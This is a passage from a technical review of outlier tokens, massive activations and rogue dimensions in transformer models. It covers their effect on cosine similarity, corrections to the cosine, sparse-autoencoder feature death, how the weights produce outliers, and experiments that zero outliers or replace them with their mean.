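The earlier estimate that the input-specific part of DINOv2's outliers is 24 to 29 units long, up to half the norm of a normal patch, uses the same arithmetic. Wang and colleagues do not report this figure, and its precision is limited by the published averages used to calculate it. The 5.5-degree angle is between per-image averages, so the estimate misses most of the variation between outliers in the same image. The estimate also converts an average angle instead of averaging the cosines. This makes it slightly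 too small if the angles vary, because $1-\cos\theta$ grows roughly with the square of the angle. If outliers were longer for some kinds of image than for others, the estimate would miss that difference too, because angles do not depend on length.

### Rogue dimensions in language models

The criticism of cosine similarity predates the debate about outlier tokens in images. In 2019, Zhelezniak and colleagues had already noted that the measure is highly sensitive to outlier dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, then examined the problem in transformer language models, where even random words have very similar vectors. Researchers call this property anisotropy and measure it as the average cosine of randomly chosen token pairs. Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine of two vectors $u$ and $v$ into a contribution from each coordinate:

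$$CC_i(u,v) = \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The contributions add up to the cosine. If all 768 coordinates mattered equally, each would supply 0.13% of it.

They computed the contributions for every layer of four models, using 500,000 random pairs from a sample of 85,000 Wikipedia tokens. They also included Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single vector regardless of context. They then removed the coordinate that contributed most and used $r^2$ to measure how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining coordinates explained.

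| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from largest coordinate | Share from top three | $r^2$ after removing the largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 0.998 |
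| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% | 0.987 |

In XLNet, one coordinate supplied more than 99% of the expected cosine. With five coordinates removed, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Timkey and van Schijndel call the dominant coordinates "rogue dimensions". These are outlier dimensions rather than outlier tokens, but the arithmetic of the cosine is the same for both.

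The mean-to-spread formula can be checked against XLNet's final layer, where coordinate 667 averages 180 and the others average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If coordinate 667 were constant, the formula would give an expected cosine of about 0.986, but the measured value is 0.884. The gap suggests that the coordinate is small at a minority of tokens. If it were near zero at about 5% of tokens, the average cosine would fall to the measured value. Moderate variation in the coordinate would not explain the gap, because a value of 120 dominates the vector almost as much as a value of 180.

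The last column of the table concerns a different problem from the average. A large constant coordinate pushes all cosines towards 1 but hardly affects which pairs are more similar than others. A coordinate that varies a lot can decide the ranking of pairs even if its mean is zero. The outlier dimensions of these models have both properties. In XLNet's final layer, $r^2$ fell to 0.028 after the removal of one coordinate, so the pairs that looked most alike were almost entirely different pairs afterwards. In GPT-2, the ranking survived the loss of one coordinate but not of several, with an $r^2$ of 0.232. (The paper prints the same values for three and five removed coordinates in every transformer layer, which looks like an error in one of the columns.)

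Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether the coordinates that dominate the cosine also dominate the model's behaviour. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured the change in the predicted word probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates barely changed the predictions, even though they dominated the cosine. This mismatch was milder in BERT. Rogue dimensions often affected the predictions more than an average coordinate did, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest.

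That result does not carry over to all newer models. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) zeroed all the outlier dimensions in the last layer at once (4 to 38 coordinates, depending on the model). Next-word accuracy clearly fell in six of eight models, all but OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, it fell from 49.9% to 32.2%. Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions raised the probability of frequent words such as "the" and "in". So a coordinate can distort a similarity score and still be useful to the model. The finding does not apply directly to massive activations, which Macocco and colleagues looked for in the last layer but did not find.

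Timkey and van Schijndel also came close to describing outlier tokens when they found that the rogue dimensions took distinctive values at full stops and at the first position of the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens elsewhere. The baseline of 0.62 is much higher than the 0.26 that Kim and colleagues found for normal image tokens. Because tokens elsewhere were already this similar, the first position does not account for all of the 0.99.

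### Corrections to the cosine

Several corrections reduce the influence of large coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel tested four of them by comparing the corrected similarities of 4,577 word pairs with human ratings. This test is reasonable for words, but no such ratings exist for outlier tokens, so we need to consider what each correction removes and what it can introduce.

Subtracting the mean removes the component that all the vectors share. This brought the models' similarity scores closer to human judgments in most cases, but it failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates varied so much that they still dominated the cosine similarity.

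Subtracting the mean from the outlier tokens' vectors makes the vectors add up to zero, so the average similarity between them is close to zero whatever they contain. If 64 centred vectors have equal length, the average is exactly −1/63. The average would therefore fall from 0.89 to about zero even if the remainders carried no information about the image. Evidence of such information would have to come from which pairs stay similar, such as two photographs of the same kind of animal.

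To remove the component that outliers share, researchers have to subtract the mean of the outlier tokens alone. In the largest DINOv2 model, outliers are only about 2.4% of patches, so the mean over all patches includes roughly 10 units from them along the high-norm direction, while each outlier has about 434. Subtracting that mean leaves the outliers almost as parallel as before.

**Standardising** also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. It was the most successful correction when compared with human ratings, and improved the results everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. Earlier work had found that vectors from the late layers correlate poorly with human judgments, but after standardisation they did about as well as those from the middle layers, because the late layers already contained the information that a few coordinates had obscured.

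Standardising can amplify noise because it gives every coordinate the same weight, including those that vary only through noise. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest massive activation averages −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6. After standardising, a value of −1,292 becomes about −1, as large as a typical deviation in any other coordinate. But in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values of this size are 8 apart. If the model runs in that format, a good part of the variation in this coordinate may be rounding error, and standardising would give it as much weight as the variation in any other coordinate.

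**Dropping the top coordinates or directions** removes the spikes. One version, called all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean and then deletes the directions with the most variance, about one for every hundred coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel deleted seven directions, which generally helped, but not in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Deleting only one direction worked better in RoBERTa, but no number helped much in GPT-2.

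Whether deleting the top directions discards anything important depends on the model. Holmström and colleagues trained linear probes to identify which of ten languages a text was in. In many middle layers, two directions held 98% of the variance, but probes restricted to those two did no better than chance. Probes on the remaining directions reached 96% to 99% accuracy, so deleting the top two in those layers would remove very little information about the language.

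*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) found the opposite in other models. They fine-tuned eight language models on five two-way classification tasks, then tried to solve each task using only the coordinate that varied most and a single cutoff value. In GPT-2, this gave an average accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 81.9% for the whole model. For judging whether film reviews were positive, accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. In BERT, average accuracy fell from 83.6% to 69.4%. Fine-tuning may have moved some of the information into those coordinates, but anyone who removed them from GPT-2 as a nuisance would have discarded a coordinate that nearly matched the whole model's average accuracy by itself.

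Dropping coordinates can also fail when the shared component has no unusually large coordinates. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a language model that carries a running state from word to word instead of using attention. The final states for ten sentences on unrelated topics had an average cosine of 0.9999. Their coordinates were all small, around 0.002 to 0.005 in the printed examples, and differed between sentences only in the third or fourth decimal place. Removing a few coordinates would change the cosine little, because no small group of them makes it high. When each sentence was instead represented by the average of its token outputs, the mean cosine was 0.453.

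**Rank correlation** replaces each value with its rank within the vector, then correlates the ranks. A spike of 2,000 counts no more than one that barely comes first. In the 768-coordinate example, where a shared spike produced a cosine of 0.89, the top rank adds only about 0.004 to the rank correlation, so the score would stay near zero. This method needs no averages over a collection of texts. It improved agreement with human ratings in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising. However, it ignores the size of the spike, which is what makes a token an outlier. It also does not remove a shared component that is spread over many coordinates, so the Mamba states would still have almost the same ordering for every sentence.

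**Measuring after layer normalisation** has the best practical justification, since attention and feed-forward blocks take normalised vectors as input. Lappe and Giese use this argument to reconcile Wang and colleagues' finding with that of Darcet and colleagues, who had trained linear probes on outlier patches and concluded that the patches store information about the whole image. A probe can give the spikes zero weight and use the other coordinates, as can the learned matrices that produce keys and values, but cosine similarity always includes the spikes. Lappe and Giese also show that the layer normalisation before the last attention block of DINOv2 scales down the register's outlier coordinates.

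In the normalisation step, only the learned weight on each coordinate can shrink the spikes relative to the rest. Without those weights, RMSNorm multiplies the whole vector by one positive number, which leaves every cosine unchanged. Ordinary layer normalisation also subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, which is usually a small change. Lappe and Giese plot the 100 largest average activations before and after normalisation. The plot shows that the spikes shrink, but averages over images cannot show how much the other coordinates vary from one image to the next.

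In language models, the similarity can survive normalisation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the extreme coordinates keep nearly fixed ratios to each other across outlier tokens. Normalisation then suppresses everything else and produces almost the same sparse vector each time. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) similarly claims that the normalised vectors of attention sinks converge to one fixed vector across samples. That paper compares vectors after the rescaling but before the learned weights are applied, because the weights differ from layer to layer. By the argument above, this comparison must give much the same result as one on the raw vectors. It confirms the direction but does not test whether the learned weights expose anything else.

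Normalisation also shrinks the input-specific part of an outlier token, and cosine similarity does not measure this change. In Wang and colleagues' DINOv2 figures, that part was estimated to be half as long as a normal token before normalisation. Normalisation gives outlier and normal tokens the same length, which reduces the input-specific part to about 7% of a normal token's length unless the learned weights restore it. Decoding and intervention experiments are needed to test whether later blocks use such a small component.

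### Learned features that never activate

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that the mean can also disable sparse autoencoders, a common tool of interpretability research. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one understandable concept. A direction that never activates is called a dead feature. With identical settings, the share of dead features was close to zero for GPT-2 and 72% for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures.

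The explanation uses the same split into mean and remainder. Before training, a feature with direction $w_i$ responds to a hidden vector $x$ with the value

$$z_i = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

and it activates only if $z_i$ is positive. The term $w_i\cdot\mu$ is the same for every input. If it is strongly negative, no input can lift the total above zero, and the feature never activates. If it is strongly positive, the feature activates on everything. Only features nearly perpendicular to the mean respond to what the input contains.

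How many features die at the start depends on the ratio of mean to spread, which Simon and colleagues call $\gamma$ and which is the same quantity as $g$. With 100,000 test inputs, the predicted share with permanently negative values is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-4.26}{g}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $g=2.8$, the value implied by Kim and colleagues' cosine, this comes to about 6%. At $g=30$, the value for Lappe and Giese's register, it is about 44%, close to the maximum of one half. Losses are larger in autoencoders that keep only the strongest few features for each input, because the features best aligned with the mean win every time. With 64 of 8,192 features kept, the corresponding formula gives about 82% and 99%.

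Simon and colleagues tested the prediction on 454 combinations of model and layer, from models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between $g$ and the share of dead features was 0.82 for permanently negative features and 0.89 for those that lose the competition. They had to rescale each token to a standard length before measuring $g$, because a few very long tokens can inflate the spread and make $g$ misleadingly low. In DINOv3-7B, a newer and larger relative of DINOv2, rescaling raised $g$ by a median factor of 5.3. Without it, the correlation across layers had the wrong sign.

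Training can revive dead features, because the autoencoder has an adjustable offset that can learn the mean, but this is slow. In synthetic data with $g$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after two million steps. Subtracting the mean from the start solved the problem in almost every case. In AlphaFold3, it reduced the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. The exception was Evo1, a genome model in which four directions hold 99% of the variance, so 73% of features were dead at the start even with the mean subtracted.

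Simon and colleagues stress that they studied outlier dimensions, not outlier tokens, but one of their results shows that nearly parallel vectors can still carry a lot of information. In a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, $g$ is about 8, so by the formula the average cosine between tokens is about 0.985. By the standard that Wang and colleagues applied to DINOv2, such vectors would contain almost no information about the input. Yet an autoencoder with 8,192 features recovered 127 of 187 known biological concepts after the mean was subtracted, compared with 73 without subtraction. That information was in the part of the vectors that barely affects the cosine. Outlier tokens may not carry as much, but a cosine of 0.985 isn't enough to show whether they do.

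### Why the same coordinates recur

Kim and colleagues could reply that the lemma explains why two outliers have a high cosine similarity when they have large entries of the same sign in the same coordinate, but not why their large entries share a coordinate and sign. The team selected tokens by their largest entry, which does not force those entries into the same coordinate. They attribute the similarity to both size and alignment, and they observe that outliers from different images have similar magnitudes in the same few coordinates.

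When vectors have several spikes, a cosine near 1 requires the spikes to have similar ratios as well as the same positions. If two tokens have large entries only in the same two coordinates, but the values are 2,000 and 1,000 for one and 1,000 and 2,000 for the other, their cosine is only 0.8. The average angles in language models are a few degrees, which implies that the ratios between the large entries hardly change, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues found directly. This fixed set of coordinates, signs and ratios is a real regularity of the model, and it is universal across the inputs tested.

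A direct way to test how much of the vector the regularity covers would be to remove the few large shared coordinates and compare the outlier tokens again. If their similarity fell to that of normal tokens, the shared component would consist of only those few coordinates. If it stayed well above that level, the tokens would also share a broader pattern that the large coordinates had hidden.

Massive activations recur across inputs, which suggests that they come from something that doesn't change between inputs, most likely the weights. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues trace them to a single layer, where unusually large normalisation and feed-forward weights align and selectively amplify the first token.

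## What the weights show about the origin of the shared component

If the shared component comes from the weights, researchers should be able to calculate its direction from the weights alone. They have done this for DINOv2 and several language models, and the calculated directions are close to those of real outliers. In language models, they have also found which block adds the component, what kind of input triggers it and which block cancels it.

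### The power method

Wang and colleagues based *SINDER* on an analogy with the power method, which multiplies a vector by the same matrix again and again. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it, and the eigenvalue is the stretch factor. With repeated multiplication, almost any vector turns towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and it keeps growing if that eigenvalue is above 1.

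If a matrix doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, ten multiplications turn the vectors (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) into (102.4, 1) and (102.4, −1). The angle between them shrinks from 169 degrees to 1.1, and each becomes about a hundred times as long. They now look like outlier tokens from two different images, but the second coordinate, the only one in which they differ, has not changed.

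Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, the blocks are nonlinear, and attention mixes the tokens, so a forward pass differs from repeated multiplication by one matrix. Wang and colleagues had to replace each layer with a matrix to use the analogy.

### Predicting the outliers of DINOv2

They first assumed that the input has only one token. Softmax then gives that token an attention weight of 1, and the attention block reduces to a chain of fixed matrices. They kept layer normalisation's learned weights but left out its division by the spread of the vector's entries, because that step is nonlinear. The feed-forward block has no exact linear form, so they passed 100,000 random vectors through its nonlinear part and fitted the matrix that best reproduced the outputs.

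If $A$ is the matrix for the attention block and $C$ the matrix for the feed-forward block, a whole layer turns $x$ into $Ex$ plus a constant, with

$$E = (I + C)(I + A)$$

The identity matrices $I$ stand for the residual stream, which carries the old vector along. Multiplying the matrices of all layers up to layer $i$ gives $G_i = E_i E_{i-1}\cdots E_0$.

Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, which splits its action into separate channels:

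$$G\,x = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x)\,u_k$$

Each channel takes the component of $x$ along an input direction $v_k$, multiplies it by a singular value $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along an output direction $u_k$. If the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ far exceeds the others, the output is roughly $\sigma_1(v_1\cdot x)\,u_1$. For nearly every $x$, the output then lies along $u_1$, the leading left singular vector, and $x$ affects only its length. Wang and colleagues predicted that outliers in layer $i$ would point along the $u_1$ of $G_i$, and called such tokens singular defects.

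They tested this on the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers. From layer 15 onwards, where outliers become visible, they averaged the outlier vectors of 500 ImageNet images and measured the angle between this average and the prediction. When the prediction used only the layer's own attention matrix, the angle stayed below 40 degrees after layer 19. When it used the composed matrix $G_i$, the fit was better in layers 15 to 19 and very close after layer 20, though the paper shows these angles only in a plot. Even 40 degrees is much smaller than the angle expected by chance, since a random direction would be nearly perpendicular to the prediction.

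Further results suggest that the large singular values help cause the outliers. When Wang and colleagues capped the singular values of all linear layers at 2.0, 1.5 and 1.3, the outliers became shorter and fewer, although too low a cap also damaged the rest of the representation. They then fine-tuned the model to make the outliers resemble neighbouring patches, allowing only the singular values to change. This training mostly lowered the singular values, with the clearest changes in layers 5 to 25.

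However, the approximation has serious gaps. It assumes a single token, but DINOv2 processes real images as hundreds or thousands of patches that attend to each other. The matrices also do not explain why only a few patches become outliers. Every patch goes through the same $G_i$, so if the leading channel dominated for all of them, they would all end up parallel, and ordinary patches do not. Within the approximation, a patch could stand out only if it had an unusually large $v_1\cdot x$, and the paper does not test whether outliers have one.

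Because Wang and colleagues compared the prediction with an average over many images, the match concerns only the shared component, not the input-specific part.

### Where language models add and cancel the component

The single-token assumption fits language models much better, because the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself. In their later study of language models, Wang and colleagues calculated the leading left singular vector of each layer separately. In LLaMA2-7B, the vector matched the measured high-norm direction in two layers, to within 6.05 degrees in layer 2, where the outliers appear, and 2.93 degrees in layer 31, where they vanish. The vectors for layers 3 to 30 were far from that direction, as expected, since those layers hardly change the outliers.

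This led the same researchers to warn against composing matrices as *SINDER* does. Once an early layer has created a strong direction, the product carries it through every later matrix, so layers that did nothing seem to have contributed. The close fit in the late layers of DINOv2 therefore does not show that those layers create the outliers.

Layer 31 needs a slightly different analysis, because a leading singular vector normally marks a direction that a layer amplifies. Write the layer as $I + R$, where $R$ is what the blocks add. If an outlier $x$ nearly vanishes, then

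$$(I+R)\,x \approx 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R\,x \approx -x$$

and $x$ should be an eigenvector of $R$ with a negative eigenvalue. Wang and colleagues found such an eigenvector in layer 31, at a small angle to the high-norm direction. Because the approximation leaves out the division by the token's length, the eigenvalue does not have to be exactly −1.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues located the same two layers without any linear approximation, by looking for blocks whose outputs contain extreme values. They repeated this for other models:

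| Model | Number of layers | Outliers appear in | Outliers disappear in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | Layer 2 | Layer 31 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | Layer 4 | Layers 39 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Layers 4 and 5 | Layers 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | Layer 5 | Layers 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | Layer 7 | Layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | Layer 7 | Layer 40 |

In all six models, a feed-forward block adds the extreme values, and attention blocks sometimes help to cancel them. Shi and colleagues call the layer where outliers appear the Massive Emergence Layer. They also found it at layer 7 in Qwen3-8B and layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B. But they report layer 6 for Llama 3.1-8B and layer 7 for its fine-tuned Instruct version, which is odd because the two models have nearly the same weights. The difference may come from their criterion for counting an activation as massive.

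The values then survive for dozens of layers, although any block could in principle subtract them. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) attributes this to "read-blindness", meaning that the query, key and value matrices and the input matrices of the feed-forward blocks are nearly insensitive to the coordinates with massive activations. Later blocks therefore barely respond to the values in these coordinates, though they still write small amounts into them. The blindness can't be complete in models where attention sinks depend on these coordinates. Even a tiny weight can have an effect when it multiplies an entry that dominates the normalised vector.

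The component is also learned. Wang and colleagues examined Pythia language models saved at different stages of training. Outliers were already present after 5,000 of 143,000 steps, and in Pythia-1B their direction changed less and less as training went on.

### The trigger and the two routes to it

To find what causes the jump in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B, Wang and colleagues decomposed the linear approximation of its feed-forward block and passed each unit-length input direction $v_k$ through the real block. Only the leading direction produced an output with an enormous norm. They call the line along it the explosion subspace. Ordinary tokens placed in first position had a component of about 1.5 along this line when they reached the block. The same tokens had a much smaller component in second position, except for the few that become outliers in any position.

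The block has a one-dimensional trigger, which a word in first position reaches through attention. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the fixed linear map that attention applies there moves the token towards the trigger. Wang and colleagues' experiment supports this, since without attention blocks only a few tokens reached high norms, including the full stop, its Chinese counterpart, the line break and the special marker that opens a text.

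The full stop evidently starts close enough to the trigger to reach it without attention. Wang and colleagues conclude that attention plays an insignificant role for outliers later in a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues, however, describe a route that involves attention. The embeddings of delimiters are nearly parallel to the learned weights of the early normalisation steps, so normalisation makes them unusually large. As a result, delimiters attend mostly to themselves and follow the same route as a first token.

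In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop of a text becomes an outlier. Every full stop starts with the same embedding, the feed-forward blocks process each token separately, and information about position enters only through attention. Attention must therefore play some part in determining which full stop becomes an outlier, perhaps because later full stops can attend to the first.

### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

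Wang and colleagues' linear matrix identifies the trigger but misses how abruptly the block responds to it. The feed-forward blocks of most recent language models compute

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot(W_{\text{up}}h)\big)$$

where $h$ is the normalised token and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that in LLaMA2-7B it changes outlier tokens very little. If we leave it out, the block multiplies two linear functions of $h$ together, and each output coordinate $k$ becomes a quadratic function:

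$$F_k(h) \approx h^\top S_k\,h$$

Here $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. For most coordinates its eigenvalues are all of modest size. For the coordinates with massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the others. Let $s$ be its eigenvector, with length 1. Then

$$F_k(h) \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

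where $\theta$ is the angle between the token and $s$, and $d$ is the squared length of a normalised token. (The paper prints the last expression with $\sqrt{d}$ and an unsquared cosine, which must be a slip.)

The square makes the block selective. A token with a cosine of 0.5 to the trigger direction gets 100 times the output of a token with a cosine of 0.05, whereas a linear block would give it 10 times as much. This helps explain why a few tokens can reach values in the thousands while the others stay ordinary.

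The eigenvector $s$ is also nearly the same for all the coordinates concerned. A token that aligns with $s$ therefore sets them all off together, and for any two of them

$$\frac{F_k(h)}{F_l(h)} \approx \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_l}$$

This ratio does not depend on the token. The sign of each coordinate is the sign of $\lambda_k$ for every token, because a square cannot be negative. This explains the fixed coordinates, signs and ratios that make the cosines of outlier tokens so high.

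### How far the quadratic account holds

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the step that leaves out SiLU. They checked six language models and found that the assumption roughly held in only one. Their own explanation starts from a single coordinate of the block's input, which is coordinate 894 in Llama 3.2-1B. When they fed in five random tokens, the first had a value of 8.8 in that coordinate, and the other four had values between −0.8 and 1.1. The first token's values in all other coordinates were below 2 in absolute value, and it was the only token that became an outlier.

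They then gave the block vectors of random numbers instead of vectors computed from text. The output had massive activations when they moved the largest number into coordinate 894, but not when they moved it into coordinate 0 or 1742. The block therefore responds to this one coordinate even when the rest of the vector doesn't correspond to any text.

Mao and colleagues also derive the block's output as the value $x$ in the triggering coordinate grows, this time with SiLU included. Both factors inside the block grow in proportion to $x$, so the output approaches $x^2 y^*$, where $y^*$ is a fixed mixture of the columns of $W_{\text{down}}$. Units that SiLU switches off drop out of the mixture. In Llama 3.2-1B, column 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients, and $y^*$, the direction that the block adds to its outliers, lies within about 0.3 degrees of that column.

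The disagreement about SiLU matters little for the trigger direction. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) searched for the unit vector that produces the largest output from the complete, nonlinear block in six language models that serve as the base of vision–language models, which take both images and text. In every version they checked, this vector matched Sun, Canziani and colleagues' eigenvector with a cosine of 0.999 to 1.000. This is probably because very few hidden units produce most of the output, and the gate and up weights of these units are nearly parallel, so their shared direction produces the largest output with or without SiLU. The quadratic formula can still get the orientation wrong, because it gives $s$ and $-s$ the same output, whereas SiLU almost switches off a unit when its input points the wrong way.

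Shi and colleagues give normalisation a larger role. At layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the normalisation step before the feed-forward block makes the first token much longer than the others, because the token's energy is concentrated in coordinates with large learned weights. When they removed this step, the massive activation remained but was much smaller. A quadratic amplifier would behave this way, since its output depends on the square of the input's length. Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold the same learned weights into the matrices of the next block, so the two accounts partly describe the same effect in different terms.

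When Shi and colleagues removed the feed-forward block of layer 7 instead, the first token still developed large values in some intermediate layers, though these faded later. They conclude that the block is the main cause, but the result is hard to reconcile with a single layer being the only cause. Ngnawé and colleagues found that their base models contain several blocks that can write massive values into the same coordinates, so another block may have partly compensated for the missing one.

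Models can also build outliers without a quadratic block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch with different kinds of blocks:

| Blocks in place of the standard feed-forward design | Largest activation | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (standard design) | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Older feed-forward design with GeLU | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| A single linear layer | 688 | 12.5 |
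| Additional attention blocks | 637 | 10.8 |

With linear or attention blocks, the large values built up over several layers instead of appearing in one. The quadratic amplifier is therefore an efficient way to make outliers, but not the reason networks make them. The outliers' exact size also seems to matter little. The team trained the standard model without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the largest activation rose to 12,275. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose slightly to 10.4.

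### Register neurons in vision transformers

Researchers have also traced outliers to a feed-forward block in some vision transformers. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* places the jump at layer 6 of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and at layer 17 of the large DINOv2 model. Wang and colleagues describe a more gradual rise in DINOv2, so the pattern may depend on the model's size or whether one plots averages or maxima.

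The output of a feed-forward block is a weighted sum,

$$F(h) = \sum_j a_j(h)\,w_j$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of hidden neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is the fixed vector that the neuron writes. In OpenCLIP, the few neurons that are consistently active at the strongest outlier patch turned out to be active at the other outlier patches as well. In DINOv2, fewer than 25 neurons stood out. The study calls them register neurons. The vectors $w_j$ of the four OpenCLIP register neurons it plots have large entries in the same coordinates, such as 408 and 579, which randomly chosen neurons do not. Whenever these neurons are active together, their sum points in much the same direction. Column 1417 in Llama 3.2-1B is the extreme case, where one neuron does nearly all the work.

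To check that the neurons cause the outliers, the researchers copied each register neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set it to zero everywhere else. The outlier moved to that patch. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, even when the researchers gave them the register neurons' high activations. High activation is therefore not enough, and the vectors that the register neurons write must matter too.

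The study concludes that register neurons have an "image-independent role" and could not be found by correlating their activations with image features. This is true of what the neurons write, but not of when they are active. Outliers tend to fall on uniform background, and register neurons are active where the outliers are, so their activations should correlate with uniform background. The study does not explain why they respond to some patches and not others.

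### What the trigger responds to

The shared component is a real property of the trained network, and researchers can calculate its direction from the weights without any input. The same is true of ordinary features, so this does not make the component meaningless. If a neuron responds to dogs, the vector it writes is also a fixed column of a weight matrix, the same for every dog. It is a dog feature because dogs activate it and other things do not. To find out what an outlier means, if anything, we have to look at which tokens activate it.

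The amplifier passes on very little else, because its output along the high-norm direction depends on the token only through the single number $s\cdot h$. Two tokens with the same $s\cdot h$ get the same addition, however different they are otherwise. Even this number barely varies among outliers. The output depends on its square, so a 5.5% variation in LLaMA2-7B's largest activation corresponds to only about 2.7% in $s\cdot h$. The rest of the token stays in the residual stream but doesn't affect the shared component.

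At the first token of a text, the trigger barely depends on which word is there. Ngnawé and colleagues placed artificial vectors in first position and found that every vector they tried set off the block if it was short enough, whatever its direction. An outlier in first position marks the start of the text, and one at a full stop or line break marks a boundary. A boundary is a real property of the text, but a coarse one that is already clear from the token itself.

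Image tokens in vision–language models have to point partly along the trigger to become outliers. In 10 of the 25 models that Ngnawé and colleagues examined, some image tokens became outliers through a block and trigger inherited from the model's text-only base. When they reached the block, these tokens had a median cosine with the trigger of 0.08 to 0.62, depending on the model, while 99% of the other tokens were below 0.05. In the other 15 models, no image token became an outlier on any of 300 photographs.

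The position of these outliers depends on the image but doesn't clearly identify its contents. In one photograph, two patches showed the same sky and only one became an outlier. The best predictor was how little a token had in common with the rest of the image before the language model began processing it. In the median model, a token that later became an outlier ranked as less typical than a randomly chosen other token about 89% of the time. The researchers could also move the outlier into a chosen region, covering about a tenth of the image, by shrinking the vectors of that region's tokens to a tenth of their length. This didn't change the vectors' directions, so the trigger responds at least partly to how short a token's vector is.

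## What happens when the shared component is replaced, transplanted or removed

To learn what later blocks use outliers for, researchers change the outliers inside a running model and measure how much worse it performs. The result depends heavily on the replacement value. Setting an outlier to zero tests whether the network relies on it at all. Replacing it with its average over many inputs tests whether the network relies on its variation, which is the only part that can carry information about the input.

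### Zero versus mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran both tests on two language models. They let each model process a text up to the layer where massive activations first appear, replaced those few entries with either zero or their average over 100 other sequences, and let the computation continue as usual. They then measured perplexity on three collections of text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

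| Model and intervention | Perplexity, WikiText | Perplexity, C4 | Perplexity, PG-19 | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B, set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B, set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
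| LLaMA2-13B, set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Zeroing at most four massive activations ruined the smaller model. After zeroing, neither model did measurably better on the five tests than random guessing, which would score about 40%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. The models also worked as before when the massive activations were set to their mean values instead of zero. Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations are fixed but essential biases.

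Replacing massive activations with their means is a weaker test than it looks. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest average 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. Each standard deviation is 5.5% of the mean's magnitude, as we would expect if the two entries grow and shrink together. If all the large entries in a token's vector grow by 5%, the vector gets longer but hardly changes direction, and RMSNorm removes the extra length. The next block would therefore receive almost the same vector with or without the replacement. The experiment confirms that the network doesn't use this variation, but normalisation had already made it nearly impossible to use.

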